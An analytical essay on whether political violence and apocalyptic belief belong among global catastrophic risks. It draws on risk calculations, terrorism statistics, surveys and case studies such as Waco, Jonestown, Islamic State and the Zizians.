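A simple calculation shows why a brief outbreak of violence might matter so much. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is normally 1% a year, spread evenly over the year, and that a two-week crisis in a nuclear-armed country multiplies the rate by ten. If *r* is the normal yearly chance, *t* the length of the crisis in years and *m* the multiplier, the crisis adds about

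r × t × (m − 1) = 0.01 × 14/365 × 9 ≈ 0.0035,

or 0.35 percentage points. (We subtract 1 from *m* because those two weeks would have carried the normal risk anyway.) The chance of war that year rises from 1% to about 1.35%. If the war would kill 500 million people, this is an expected loss of about 1.7 million lives, compared with the Capitol attack's five deaths.

Other multipliers give very different results:

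| Multiplier during the two weeks | Change in the year's chance of war (percentage points) | Change in expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −0.02 | −96,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | +0.004 | +19,000 |
| 2 | +0.04 | +190,000 |
| 10 | +0.35 | +1.7 million |

The first row is possible because officers may check orders more carefully during a crisis, and rival governments may avoid anything that looks like a threat. The multiplier could therefore be below one, but we can't determine from the calculation whether it is.

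How often such crises happen also matters. If there is one every twenty years, even a tenfold multiplier adds less than 0.02 percentage points to the average annual risk. Reducing the normal risk from 1% to 0.98% would do slightly more good than preventing all of these crises. Someone who accepts the tenfold figure might still conclude that ordinary arms control deserves more effort.

Nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with one another, so nobody can estimate the multiplier from past wars. Researchers would have to study near misses instead, such as false alarms, unexplained changes in alert levels and orders that broke procedure. They could compare how often these happen during violent domestic crises and in calmer times.

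Suppose a serious incident normally happens once a year. Ten two-week crises last 20 weeks, so we would expect about 0.4 incidents during them at the normal rate and about 4 if crises raised the rate tenfold. Researchers could probably detect that difference. If crises only doubled the rate, we would expect 0.8 incidents, which researchers could not tell apart from chance. They would also have to allow for investigators looking harder for mistakes made during a crisis. Even a tenfold rise in incidents would mean a tenfold rise in the risk of war only if each incident were as likely to lead to war as in normal times. The events of January 2021 are a single case, so they cannot give us a rate and could show at most how a president might misuse nuclear weapons during a crisis.

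### Does distrust cause both?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute linked the Capitol attack to climate change and COVID-19 through disinformation. One possible explanation is that distrust of officials and scientists leads people both to storm a parliament and to refuse a vaccine. Another is that party loyalty leads to both, and distrust only accompanies it. The Bulletin's 2021 account is consistent with both explanations. Its board blamed false information, but it also wrote that the public response to the pandemic had "fractured along ideological lines", and that political figures and partisan media had often driven the falsehoods.

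If either version is right, violence and failed safeguards will tend to occur together even when violence does not damage the safeguards. Imagine 100 countries, half with high distrust and half with low. In the high-distrust half, 40% have political riots and 60% handle a pandemic badly. In the other half, 10% have riots and 20% handle it badly. Suppose also that within each half, riots make no difference to how a country handles the pandemic. Of the 25 countries with riots, 13 (52%) would handle it badly, compared with 27 (36%) of the 75 without riots. The gap is 16 percentage points, even though preventing every riot would not have improved any country's response.

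The disinformation link therefore supports the third position less than it first seems to, because it doesn't show that political violence raises the risk. It may still be a good reason to worry about disinformation.

The evidence that disinformation causes violence is also mixed. In White's attack on the CDC, a false belief about a vaccine apparently led directly to violence, and general distrust of government isn't needed to explain both. But millions of people share his view of the vaccines and have never attacked anyone. Tens of millions of Republicans doubted Biden's victory, but only a tiny fraction took part in the attack on the Capitol. Something else must have determined which doubters went to Washington and fought the police. It takes much less to refuse a vaccine or vote against a climate law, so disinformation probably does most of its damage to safeguards through people who are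 never violent.

Hostility between groups sometimes precedes false stories about a disease. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *75 years and counting* (2021) describes research by a team working with Princeton professor Jacob Shapiro, which connected false stories about COVID-19 in South Asia with long-standing tensions between religious groups. Correcting those stories would not remove the hostility, which could lead to new false stories about the next disease.

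Researchers could test whether distrust is a common cause by following the same people for several years and checking whether, within each party, a loss of trust comes before both vaccine refusal and support for violence. A better test would be an experiment that raises trust in local doctors, for example, and then measures both outcomes. Vaccine refusal would be fairly easy to measure from vaccination records. The effect on violence would be harder to measure, because very few people commit political violence and many who approve of it in a survey would never take part.

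## The case for leaving political violence out

People who take the fourth position would leave political violence to those who study terrorism and politics, because how much it raises the risk of some other catastrophe is very hard to measure, even though it is easy to argue that it does. This position appears mainly in catalogues of global catastrophic risks that have no entry for political violence. An entry may be missing for reasons unrelated to anyone's judgement of the subject, so its absence is not an argument for the position. But a defender of these catalogues could give four arguments for the omission, based on scale, focus, trust and repression.

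### What the catalogues include

The most official list of hazards is in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which the research organisation RAND produced for the US government. The report assesses six hazards: artificial intelligence, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The list comes from a law that Congress passed in 2022, so the omission of political violence reflects what Congress asked for, not a finding that it is harmless.

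Their assessment does include terrorism, but groups it by weapon. The literature search on pandemics covered bioterrorism, and the one on nuclear war covered nuclear terrorism. They also searched for words beginning with "apocalyp" and "omnicid", but as other names for a catastrophe, not to find people who hope for one. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) likewise treats nuclear terrorism alongside nuclear war. RAND studies terrorists themselves elsewhere, as in *Terrorism Net Assessment* (Kelly, Gompert and Sudkamp, 2023), which concentrates on large jihadist groups and on scattered networks of small cells and individuals.

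Academic research shows a similar gap. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) took 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk and grouped them by how many references they share. None of the ten resulting clusters, which cover topics such as AI, climate change, pandemics and food security, is about political violence. But there is no cluster for nuclear war either, because most research on nuclear war has few references in common with the rest of the field. The lack of a cluster on political violence therefore doesn't show that researchers have considered the subject and rejected it.

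The lists also differ from one another. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risk Report 2026* (2026) has a section on ecological collapse, which is not one of RAND's six hazards.

Lists with a lower threshold do include political violence. Britain's National Risk Register covers terrorism and public disorder, and the World Economic Forum's 2025 report counted coups and terrorism under "state-based armed conflict". Neither list is limited to risks that threaten ten million people. The British register covers emergencies in one country, and the Forum's report shows risks as political and business leaders perceive them, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020 Annual Report* (2020).

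### The scale of attacks

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, far more than any earlier terrorist attack. It would take more than 3,300 attacks of that size to kill ten million people, the lower of the common thresholds for a global catastrophe. On this view, terrorism is a grave problem but on a much smaller scale, and nothing in its record suggests that it could cause a global catastrophe.

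The usual reply is that past attacks are a poor guide to the worst case, because the sizes of terrorist attacks are "heavy-tailed". Most attacks kill few people or none, but the largest kill far more than the average, so a future attack may be far deadlier than any so far. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used this property to ask whether 11 September was an outlier.

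They started with 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 and removed the attack on New York, which their database put at 2,749 deaths. The largest remaining attack was a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people. They then drew a random sample of the same size from the remaining attacks, allowing repeats, and fitted a curve to those that killed at least ten people. From the curve, they calculated the chance that at least one attack would be as deadly as the New York attack. They did this 10,000 times and averaged the results to account for chance in which large attacks occurred.

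One curve that fits well is a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills exactly *x* people is proportional to x^(−2.4). The chance that it kills *at least* x people then falls as x^(−1.4), so each doubling in size makes attacks about 2.6 times rarer. Two other curves fit about equally well, and Clauset and Woodard gave results for all three. They also forecast the chance of another such attack in 2012–2021, for three assumptions about how common terrorism would be:

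| Curve | 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, 400 deadly attacks a year | 2012–2021, 2,000 a year | 2012–2021, 10,000 a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

A version of the power law that also estimated from the data where the tail begins gave a 35% probability of an attack on the scale of 11 September in the historical period, so the estimates range from 11% to 35%. An attack of that size was therefore not a statistical outlier.

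Clauset and Woodard's forecasts are based on the assumption that whatever produces terrorist attacks stays the same, which the two admit is unlikely in the long run. A comment on their paper, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), objects to predicting rare events from history alone.

The heavy tail is a good answer to anyone who thinks that nothing much worse than 11 September can happen because nothing has. It is a much weaker answer when the threshold is ten million. We can extend the power law that far to see what it implies. Ten million is about 3,638 times 2,749, and

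3,638^1.4 ≈ 97,000,

so attacks that kill ten million people would be about 97,000 times rarer than attacks as deadly as the one on New York. At the rate of 1968–2007, the chance of one comes to about 1 in 270,000 over forty years, or 1 in 11 million per year.

I would not put any weight on the exact figure, and neither should anyone else.

The calculation extrapolates to an attack thousands of times larger than any in the data. Clauset and Woodard found a flatter curve for international attacks, with an exponent of 1.93 compared with 2.4 for the full data. Using that curve, the chance over forty years is about 1 in 3,200, roughly 85 times higher. Using the log-normal curve, it would be far lower. Most of the deadly attacks involved explosives, guns or fire. A contagious pathogen need not follow a curve fitted to such attacks, because it keeps spreading after its release.

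Even so, a very low probability would not by itself keep terrorism off the list. Willis and colleagues estimate that an asteroid large enough to devastate the whole planet hits about once every ten million years, which is close to the power-law estimate for terrorism. They also include AI, although they found little empirical evidence about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The asteroid estimate rests on much better evidence than the terrorism one, and such an impact could kill far more than ten million people. But anyone who excludes terrorism as too improbable has to explain why asteroids should stay on the list.

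The scale argument is a strong reason to leave out car bombs and riots, but not wars and murderous governments, several of which have caused more than ten million deaths. It also does not count against the claim that violence is a risk factor, because that claim does not depend on how many people the violence itself kills.

### Losing focus

Another worry is that counting risk factors would make the study of global catastrophic risk too broad. If political violence belongs in the field because it weakens institutions, then so do corruption, poverty and bad schools.

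Willis and colleagues show how far this reasoning can extend. They cite a United Nations report which found that progress is weak on more than half of the targets in the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's programme against poverty and other problems, and has stalled or reversed on another 30%. They argue that such failures can increase inequality and make societies less stable, which could lead to conflict and so raise the risk of nuclear war, deliberate epidemics and the misuse of AI. Each step is plausible, but a field that took on everything at the start of that chain would have no boundary.

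Research on global catastrophic risk is also a small field. Jehn and colleagues count around 150 publications a year. The total dipped in 2020, when work on pandemics increased and work on every other topic fell or stayed level, and they suggest that researchers may have switched to COVID-19. A similar switch to domestic politics would leave fewer people working on topics such as food supplies after a nuclear war, while terrorism already has plenty of specialists.

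This is a good reason for a strict test, but not for leaving out every form of political violence. Jehn and colleagues describe a scheme by Shahar Avin and others that classifies catastrophes by the critical systems they affect, how the harm spreads around the world, and the failures of prevention or mitigation that allow it. A risk factor should be specific enough to describe under each of these headings. "Poverty" is too vague, but a shortage of laboratories that can identify a new virus is specific enough, because an outbreak could then spread abroad before anyone noticed it.

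### Losing trust

Preparing for catastrophes needs support from more than one party. A Republican and a Democratic senator sponsored the 2022 law that led to RAND's assessment. If researchers pass judgement on domestic politics, people on the side they criticise may stop listening to them about pandemics too.

In polls soon after the attack on the U.S. Capitol, 45% of Republicans favoured it, according to Good Authority's *The assault on the U.S. Capitol opens a new chapter* (2021). Quick polls after a shocking event are unreliable, but even half that share would be millions of voters.

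Official threat lists can also look partisan when they change with the president. Mother Jones (2021) contrasted how US intelligence agencies treated violent extremism in their threat reports of 2019, under Trump, and 2021, under Biden. The 2021 report said the threat had increased since 2015. Counts by independent researchers supported this, but a sceptical reader could easily attribute the change between reports to the election.

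The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute tried to deal with the problem in the newsletter that condemned the "violent insurrection", by calling itself nonpartisan and welcoming "constructive contributions from people of all political views". The condemnation is compatible with being nonpartisan if that means judging the same act the same way whoever commits it. Readers will decide whether the Institute does this by what it publishes when the attackers come from the left.

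Avoiding every subject that divides the parties would also leave out too much. Climate change divides American voters at least as sharply as the Capitol attack does, and it is one of RAND's six hazards. The trust argument is therefore better as advice on how to write about political violence than as a reason to leave it out. It also depends on a factual claim, which researchers could test by giving Republicans and Democrats a report on pandemic risk, with a passage about the Capitol attack in half of the copies, and asking how much they trust the advice on pandemics.

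### A licence for repression

Calling a movement a threat to humanity may do more harm than the movement would. Kallenborn and Ackerman's work can be used to support either side of this argument. They propose that governments assign police or intelligence agencies to watch for groups that want to destroy humanity, including organisations "with active apocalyptic beliefs that have not engaged in terrorist activity".

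Aum Shinrikyo is the best case for the proposal. Kallenborn and Ackerman say it began as a religious organisation and turned to violence after failing to win election to Japan's parliament. An agency that waited for a first attack would have started monitoring it too late. But an agency that didn't wait would also watch many believers who will never hurt anyone, and Kallenborn and Ackerman accept that this is difficult to reconcile with freedom of religion and speech.

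They also acknowledge where it could lead. The United States justified torture and the invasion of Iraq as ways to prevent another 11 September, and they ask what a government might permit itself if it thought humanity's survival was at stake. They warn that even a government that didn't believe this could use the threat of existential terrorism as a "smokescreen" for brutality. In another scenario, officials introduce total surveillance out of real concern for security and authoritarians later take it over, so an attempt to prevent one existential catastrophe helps to cause another.

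Researchers in other parts of the field share this worry. Jehn and colleagues cite McLaren and Corry, who fear that treating climate change as a security threat could justify draconian crackdowns on protesters and migrants. They also cite Foa and Welzel, who found that a threat like COVID-19 makes people more open to authority.

After the Capitol attack, RUSI's *Far-Right Extremism in the US* described America's "massive security apparatus" turning on a domestic threat. Good Authority pointed out that many of the attackers belonged to a large, open movement with many peaceful supporters, so a label for the whole movement would have covered millions of innocent people. Prosecutors instead charged individuals with particular crimes, as a free country should.

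One reply to the repression argument is that governments can watch for dangerous conduct without listing dangerous beliefs. Kallenborn and Ackerman also recommend monitoring access to technologies such as synthetic biology, which would catch a secular group as readily as a religious one. This would probably detect a group later than surveillance of its sermons would, but governments would have to accept that delay to leave peaceful believers alone.

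### A rule for what to include

A workable rule would treat hazards and risk factors separately. A form of political violence counts as a hazard if someone can describe how it could itself kill ten million people, using means that exist or that people are trying to develop. It counts as a risk factor if it meets four conditions:

1. Researchers can name the catastrophe, the safeguard or decision that the violence affects, and the way the harm would spread beyond one country.
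2. The effect would show up in something they can observe before a catastrophe, such as near misses.
3. On plausible assumptions, the added risk is at least as large as that of a hazard already on the list.
4. The entry describes acts and circumstances, not a movement or a faith, and covers the same act by the other side.

The Capitol attack was not a hazard by this rule. Researchers at the University of Maryland asked that month whether far-right groups in the United States could carry out "something catastrophic", and noted that most of the groups' attacks so far had been unsophisticated. They also mentioned that Ashli Babbitt had once worked at a nuclear power plant. Her former job is a reason to vet nuclear workers carefully, but it did not change what the crowd at the Capitol could do.

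Most of the proposed links to other catastrophes also fail. Disinformation and travel to Washington could have caused the same harm without any violence, and nobody has named a safeguard against genocide that the attack weakened.

The link to nuclear weapons is stronger because it involves a specific catastrophe and a specific decision, the launch order, which the president has sole authority to give. Researchers could also look for near misses. The added risk could be large enough to matter. In the earlier calculation, a two-week crisis that raised the rate of nuclear war by a tenth added about 1 in 26,000 to the year's risk, nearly 400 times the yearly chance of a planet-wide asteroid disaster. The link therefore deserves study, but nobody has yet shown that the risk is real.

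The entry would read something like "violent struggles over who governs a nuclear-armed state". It would cover the Capitol attack, the Wagner mercenaries' march towards Moscow in June 2023, and any left-wing crowd that tried to stop an inauguration by force.

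## Does apocalyptic belief lead to violence?

For the great majority of people, beliefs about the end of the world are a poor guide to what they will do. Hundreds of millions of people say that the end is near, and hardly any of them attack anyone. A rule that lists violent acts and leaves out faiths makes sense only if beliefs are a poor guide to behavior. But a few movements have killed in ways that are hard to explain without their prophecies, so something besides the belief must set them apart.

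### How common the belief is

In 2010, 41% of Americans told pollsters that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, a figure Torres cites to show how widespread apocalyptic belief already is. The Pew Research Center conducted the largest of the newer surveys, questioning 10,156 adults in April 2022. The following month, Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues asked 8,620 adults a similar question for *Views of democracy and society and support for political violence* (2023). YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025) and Verasight's *Just over half believe the final battle between good and evil* (2026) are polls of about 1,000 people each. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* describes a survey in which the psychologist Matthew Billet asked 1,409 Americans about religious and secular versions of the end of the world.

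| Survey | Belief | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | We are living in the end times | 39% |
| Pew Research Center | Jesus will definitely or probably return in my lifetime | 10% |
| Wintemute and colleagues | Chaos in America is evidence of the biblical end times (strong agreement only) | 19% |
| UC Irvine (Billet's study) | The world will end in my lifetime | About 33% |
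| YouGov | The end predicted in the Book of Revelation will come in my lifetime | 14% |
| Verasight | The final battle between good and evil is upon us | 52% |

Differences in wording explain most of the spread in these estimates. Verasight's statement continued "and we must stand with the full armor of God", a New Testament image of faith and prayer that many churchgoers would accept at any time. Pew let people answer that they weren't sure whether Jesus would return in their lifetime, and 27% of adults did, so the drop from 41% to 10% does not mean three-quarters of believers have changed their minds. Billet recruited from six groups, including Jews, Muslims and people with no religion, so his figure may not match the country as a whole.

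Apocalyptic belief does not seem to be a strong cause of violence, since it is especially common in historically Black Protestant churches, which are better known for non-violent politics. According to Pew Research Center, 76% of Protestants in these churches say we are living in the end times, compared with 63% of evangelicals and 27% of Catholics. Yet very few of the people who attacked the US Capitol in 2021 were Black.

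Many people also hold the belief loosely. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people around the world said the end was near. About 8% expected it that December, when the Mayan calendar reset, but few seem to have lost sleep or taken out large loans they never expected to repay. In YouGov's poll, about half of Americans had heard a prediction that the Rapture would come on 23 September 2025. Only 5% of those who had heard it said they had thought it would definitely or probably come true. YouGov asked two days after that date, so some believers may have been too embarrassed to admit it.

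None of this rules out apocalyptic belief as an important cause of violence among a small number of people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 26 million of America's 260 million adults expect the world to end soon, and that this belief raises their chance of committing political violence in a given year from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. The believers would then produce 260 attackers a year, and the other 234 million adults would produce 234. More than half of the attackers would be believers, but the belief would still be useless for identifying violent people, because 99,999 out of every 100,000 believers would have done nothing.

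### Assaulted, fragile and revolutionary movements

Catherine Wessinger, who coined the term "catastrophic millennialism", compared how different movements had come to end in violence. She calls a movement "assaulted" if outsiders attack it because they think it is dangerous, and "fragile" if its members turn to violence to preserve their goal when the movement's own failures and outside pressure together threaten it. In a "revolutionary" movement, believers think they must overthrow an evil order by force.

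The Branch Davidians are the best known of her assaulted movements. Their leader, David Koresh, taught that he alone could open the seven seals of the Book of Revelation. On 28 February 1993 federal agents came to search the group's home near Waco, Texas, for illegal weapons, and four agents and six Davidians died in a gunfight. Koresh had long predicted an attack by the forces of "Babylon", and to his followers the raid seemed to fulfil that prediction. During the siege that followed, two scholars of religion tried to convince him that the prophecy left him time to write out his interpretation of the seals. He promised to come out when he had finished, but the FBI thought he was stalling. On the 51st day agents pumped tear gas into the building, fires broke out, and 76 people died.

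A later official inquiry concluded that Davidians had lit the fires. Koresh had also stockpiled guns and sexually abused girls, so calling the group "assaulted" doesn't imply that it was innocent. Wessinger argues that the authorities' actions matched the group's apocalyptic expectations so closely that members came to see surrender as a betrayal of God.

Jonestown is the standard example of a fragile group. Jim Jones moved about a thousand members of his Peoples Temple from California to a farming settlement in Guyana, where they hoped to build a socialist paradise free of racism. The farm could not feed them all, Jones was ill and dependent on drugs, and former members were campaigning to get their relatives out. In November 1978 a US congressman, Leo Ryan, came to investigate and left with more than a dozen people who wanted to go home. Temple gunmen killed him and four others at the airstrip.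 Jones then told his followers that soldiers would come for their children, and 909 people died of poison, about a third of them minors. A secure community would have survived the loss of so few members, but Jones treated their departure as the end of Jonestown.

Wessinger counts the Taiping and the Nazis as revolutionary. The men who seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca on 20 November 1979 are a much smaller example. Their leader, Juhayman al-Otaybi, thought that the Saudi monarchy was corrupt and that his brother-in-law was the Mahdi. Several hundred armed followers took over the mosque and called on worshippers to swear allegiance. They expected the earth to swallow the army that marched against them, as a prophecy foretold. The prophecy failed, and the army retook the building after two weeks. Well over 200 people died, including the supposed Mahdi.

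The attackers in Mecca chose their target and date on the basis of doctrine, which also led them to expect victory. At Waco and Jonestown, doctrine mainly shaped how people who had been living together for years reacted to pressure. This distinction is useful in practice because police can influence the pressure on a group. Wessinger's scheme has the same weakness for forecasting as Frances Flannery's, because she knew how each case ended and real groups don't keep to one type. She classifies Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in Tokyo, as fragile, although it was also arming for war.

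### When the date passes

A failed prophecy could be dangerous, particularly if disappointment makes believers more committed. The idea that it does comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers infiltrated a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said that extraterrestrials had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. Neither the flood nor the flying saucers that were to rescue her followers came. The psychologists reported that the group kept its faith and started seeking converts to relieve the conflict between belief and fact, which Festinger called cognitive dissonance.

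Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, uses newly unsealed archives to argue almost the reverse. Martin's followers had been seeking converts well before December, and one had sent two press releases. After the flood failed to arrive, Martin recanted and the group dissolved. The researchers had also interfered a great deal. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted he had "precipitated" the climax of the story.

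Later studies mostly fit Kelly's version. A Baha'i group shrank and became discouraged after its predicted apocalypse failed to happen, and Jehovah's Witnesses made fewer efforts to convert people after their predictions failed. However, Gordon Melton and Lorne Dawson had concluded in two influential reviews that most groups survive a failed prophecy. Kelly replies that scholars tend to find the groups that lasted, and says that two of Melton's five survivors had fallen apart immediately.

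If Kelly is right, members usually leave a group after its prophecy fails. This happened with Chen Tao, a Taiwanese group in Garland, Texas, whose leader announced that God would appear there on 31 March 1998. Police prepared quietly, and nobody besieged the house. When God did not appear, the leader told reporters that they could ignore his predictions, and most of his followers drifted away.

There is at least one exception. In Uganda in 2000, the leaders of the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God faced unrest among members over a failed prophecy, and 778 people died in the killings that followed, by Torres's count. An idea can also last longer than the group that organised around it. QAnon's followers awaited mass arrests they called "the Storm". Joe Biden's inauguration should have ended that belief, but the share of Americans who told the polling organisation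 PRRI that a storm was coming went from 20% in March 2021 to 22% in a later poll that Wintemute and colleagues cite.

### Prophecy and recruitment in Islamic State

Islamic State had a more exact timetable than most apocalyptic movements. Torres writes that its adherents regarded their leader as the eighth of twelve caliphs before the apocalypse. They expected to defeat the armies of "Rome", meaning the West, near the small Syrian town of Dabiq. Part of the victorious army would then take Constantinople, the Antichrist would appear, and Jesus would descend in Damascus.

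The best evidence that Islamic State leaders based decisions on prophecy comes from the group's early years. William McCants, a scholar of jihadism, writes that Abu Ayyub al-Masri, who led al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, hurried to proclaim an Islamic state in 2006 because he thought the Mahdi would arrive within a year. The group's chief judge complained to al-Qaeda's leaders that Masri was basing decisions on this belief. The new state controlled little territory, made enemies of other Sunni insurgents, and had nearly collapsed by 2010.

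Under Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, who took over that year, the group shifted its emphasis from the Mahdi to the caliphate, and prophecy became prominent in its propaganda. The group captured Dabiq in the summer of 2014, although the town had little military value, and named an English-language magazine after it. That November it released a video in which a fighter stood in Dabiq over the severed head of Peter Kassig, an American aid worker, and said the group was eagerly waiting for the rest of America's armies.

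In October 2016, Syrian rebels with Turkish support advanced on Dabiq, the town where Islamic State had said a prophesied great battle would take place. The group's fighters put up little resistance and left. It had already replaced its magazine, Dabiq, with one under another name, and it told its followers that the great battle was still to come. Commanders who were certain of victory at Dabiq would presumably have stayed to fight. The retreat suggests that they put military judgement ahead of the prophecy when the two conflicted. It doesn't prove that nobody believed the prophecy, since a sincere believer could answer that the rebels weren't the army it described.

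Prophecy alone cannot have been enough to recruit people. In a 2012 Pew poll that Torres quotes, 67% of Tunisians expected the Mahdi to appear in their lifetime. By common estimates, about 6,000 Tunisians went to fight in Syria and Iraq. That is unusually many for the country's size, but only roughly one for every 900 adults who held the belief. Turkey had almost the same share of believers (68%) and many times the population, yet by most counts fewer fighters came from there than from Tunisia. On leaked entry forms, about 70% of recruits rated their own knowledge of Islamic law as basic.

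As propaganda, the prophecies probably helped to draw in some young men who would otherwise have stayed out of the war, by promising them a part in the last battle. A commander who uses prophecy cynically can do as much damage with such recruits as one who believes it.

### Approval, willingness and conduct

Surveys can measure beliefs and attitudes to violence in the same people, but holding such attitudes is very different from committing violence. In the 2022 survey by Wintemute and colleagues, 32.8% of respondents thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one political objective. Each person was asked about 13 of 17 objectives, such as stopping voter intimidation and reinforcing the police. When asked about political violence "in general", only 3.0% said it was usually or always justified. And 2.1% said they would be very or completely willing to kill someone in a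 situation where they thought political violence was justified.

At most 11% of strong believers in the end times were willing to kill. Strong believers made up 19.3% of the sample and people willing to kill made up 2.1%, so the share would reach 11% (2.1 ÷ 19.3) only if everyone willing to kill was also a strong believer. The true share is almost certainly smaller.

Stated willingness is a very poor guide to conduct. The 2.1% would amount to about 5.5 million American adults, whereas extremists of all kinds kill fewer than a hundred people in the United States in most years. Part of the gap comes from careless answers. In four survey experiments with 4,904 people, published in 2022, Sean Westwood and colleagues asked more specific questions and allowed for inattentive respondents. Their median estimate of support for partisan violence was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in earlier work. They also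 found that inattention had exaggerated the links between support for violence and other traits by a factor of four. Inattention could also exaggerate a link with apocalyptic belief, because someone who clicks "agree" without reading will seem both to expect the end and to favour violence. As precautions, Wintemute's team varied the order of the answers and counted only responses stronger than "somewhat" or "sometimes".

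*Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of respondents who thought violence was justified for at least one of 20 objectives rose from 32.3% to 35.6% in a year, while the share very or completely willing to kill fell slightly to 1.8%. Approval of violence was common on both sides, at 52.2% among Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement and 32.1% among strong Democrats.

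Estimates of support for QAnon beliefs depend heavily on which survey answers one counts. In 2022, 10.0% of respondents agreed strongly or very strongly that a storm was coming soon to sweep away the elites, and another 19.6% agreed somewhat. The first group alone represents about 26 million American adults, but prosecutors have connected only a tiny number of QAnon followers with violence.

A better question would separate people who expect a catastrophe from people who want one. *Expectations of and perceived need for civil war in the USA*, which reports the 2023 round of the same survey, comes close to doing this. It found that 5.7% of respondents strongly agreed that civil war was coming in the next few years. Of these, 38.4%, or 2.2% of all respondents, also strongly agreed that the country needs one "to set things right". Most people who expected a civil war therefore did not strongly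 agree that it was needed. Similarly, most people who expect Armageddon do not plan to bring it about.

Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux have studied the wish for destruction apart from any belief in prophecy. Their "need for chaos" scale asks people whether they agree with statements such as that society should be burned to the ground, and about a quarter of an early sample did. Across eight American studies, published together in 2023, people with high scores were more willing to share hostile political rumours, whichever party the rumours attacked. The researchers attribute this to people who crave status and feel shut out of it. Because the studies measured willingness to share rumours, they provide little evidence about who would commit violence. They do suggest that some people who talk about collapse are drawn to the destruction itself and have no interest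 in what comes afterwards.

Billet's team studied how apocalyptic belief affects people's politics. Their paper, *End of world beliefs are common*, describes six pilot studies with 2,079 people, which they used to build a questionnaire. The questionnaire measures how near people think the end is, whether they think humans or God will cause it, how much control they feel they have, and whether they think the end will be good or bad. Each participant then read about one kind of global risk, such as pandemics or nuclear war.

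People who thought the end was near took the risks more seriously and were more willing to support "extreme action" against them. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, explains that this meant measures such as spending a huge part of the national budget on the problem or imposing martial law, not private violence. People who thought God would bring about the end were less willing to support such measures, which fits the old worry that passive belief leads people to give up on prevention. These patterns held after the researchers controlled for conservatism, fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking, but a survey taken at one time cannot show that the beliefs caused the attitudes.

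Participants who thought the end of the world would be good were more tolerant of the risks but also more supportive of extreme action against them. The researchers found this puzzling. It might reflect careless answers like those Westwood found, or some people may like drastic events.

### Violence over the environment and AI

Fear of a secular catastrophe can also lead to violence, and environmental fears have the longer record. Members of the Earth Liberation Front burned down a ski resort in Vail, Colorado, in 1998 and attacked many other sites. In 2007 a federal court in Oregon sentenced ten people for a series of such fires, which had caused more than $40 million in damage and killed nobody. The deadliest American attack in which environmental fears played some part was committed by a right-wing racist, who murdered 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, in 2019. In a manifesto,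 he had complained about pollution and overconsumption and concluded that the country needed fewer people. But the environment seems to have been mostly an extra excuse, since the manifesto's main theme was a "Hispanic invasion", he targeted Hispanic people, and he pleaded guilty to federal hate crimes.

According to Wintemute and colleagues, 8.9% of Americans in 2025 thought force or violence was usually or always justified to protect the environment or stop climate change, up from 6.7% the year before. More people thought it was justified to stop illegal immigration (14.3%) or police violence (13.2%), neither of which is an apocalyptic concern.

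The deaths most often linked with fears about AI are those connected with the "Zizians", a small group around a blogger known as Ziz. Several members had belonged to the rationalist community of the San Francisco Bay Area, where many people worry that AI could destroy humanity, but they had fallen out with it. Six people have died:

- In November 2022 members of the group allegedly attacked their landlord in Vallejo, California, with a sword. He shot one of them dead.
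- At the end of that year someone killed the parents of another member at their home in Pennsylvania.
- In January 2025 someone stabbed the landlord to death shortly before he was due to testify. Prosecutors charged a man with links to the group and alleged that he had killed a witness.
- Three days later a US Border Patrol agent and a member of the group died in a shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont. Prosecutors charged the driver of the car, who survived, with murder.

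These allegations link the violence to a quarrel over rent, a witness and a traffic stop. Nobody has shown that fear of AI motivated any of the deaths. The group's ideas included militant veganism and a theory that one should never give in to a threat. That theory could help explain why ordinary conflicts turned deadly. If so, the Zizians would be closer to what Wessinger calls a fragile movement, closed off and under pressure, than to people trying to prevent an apocalypse.

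The next case involved AI directly, but no attack has been reported. On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay inside because of a threat. The suspect was a co-founder of Stop AI, a protest group that had blocked the company's doors and was committed to non-violence. Stop AI said that he had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money, and that his remarks made the group fear he would get a weapon and use it on employees of AI companies.

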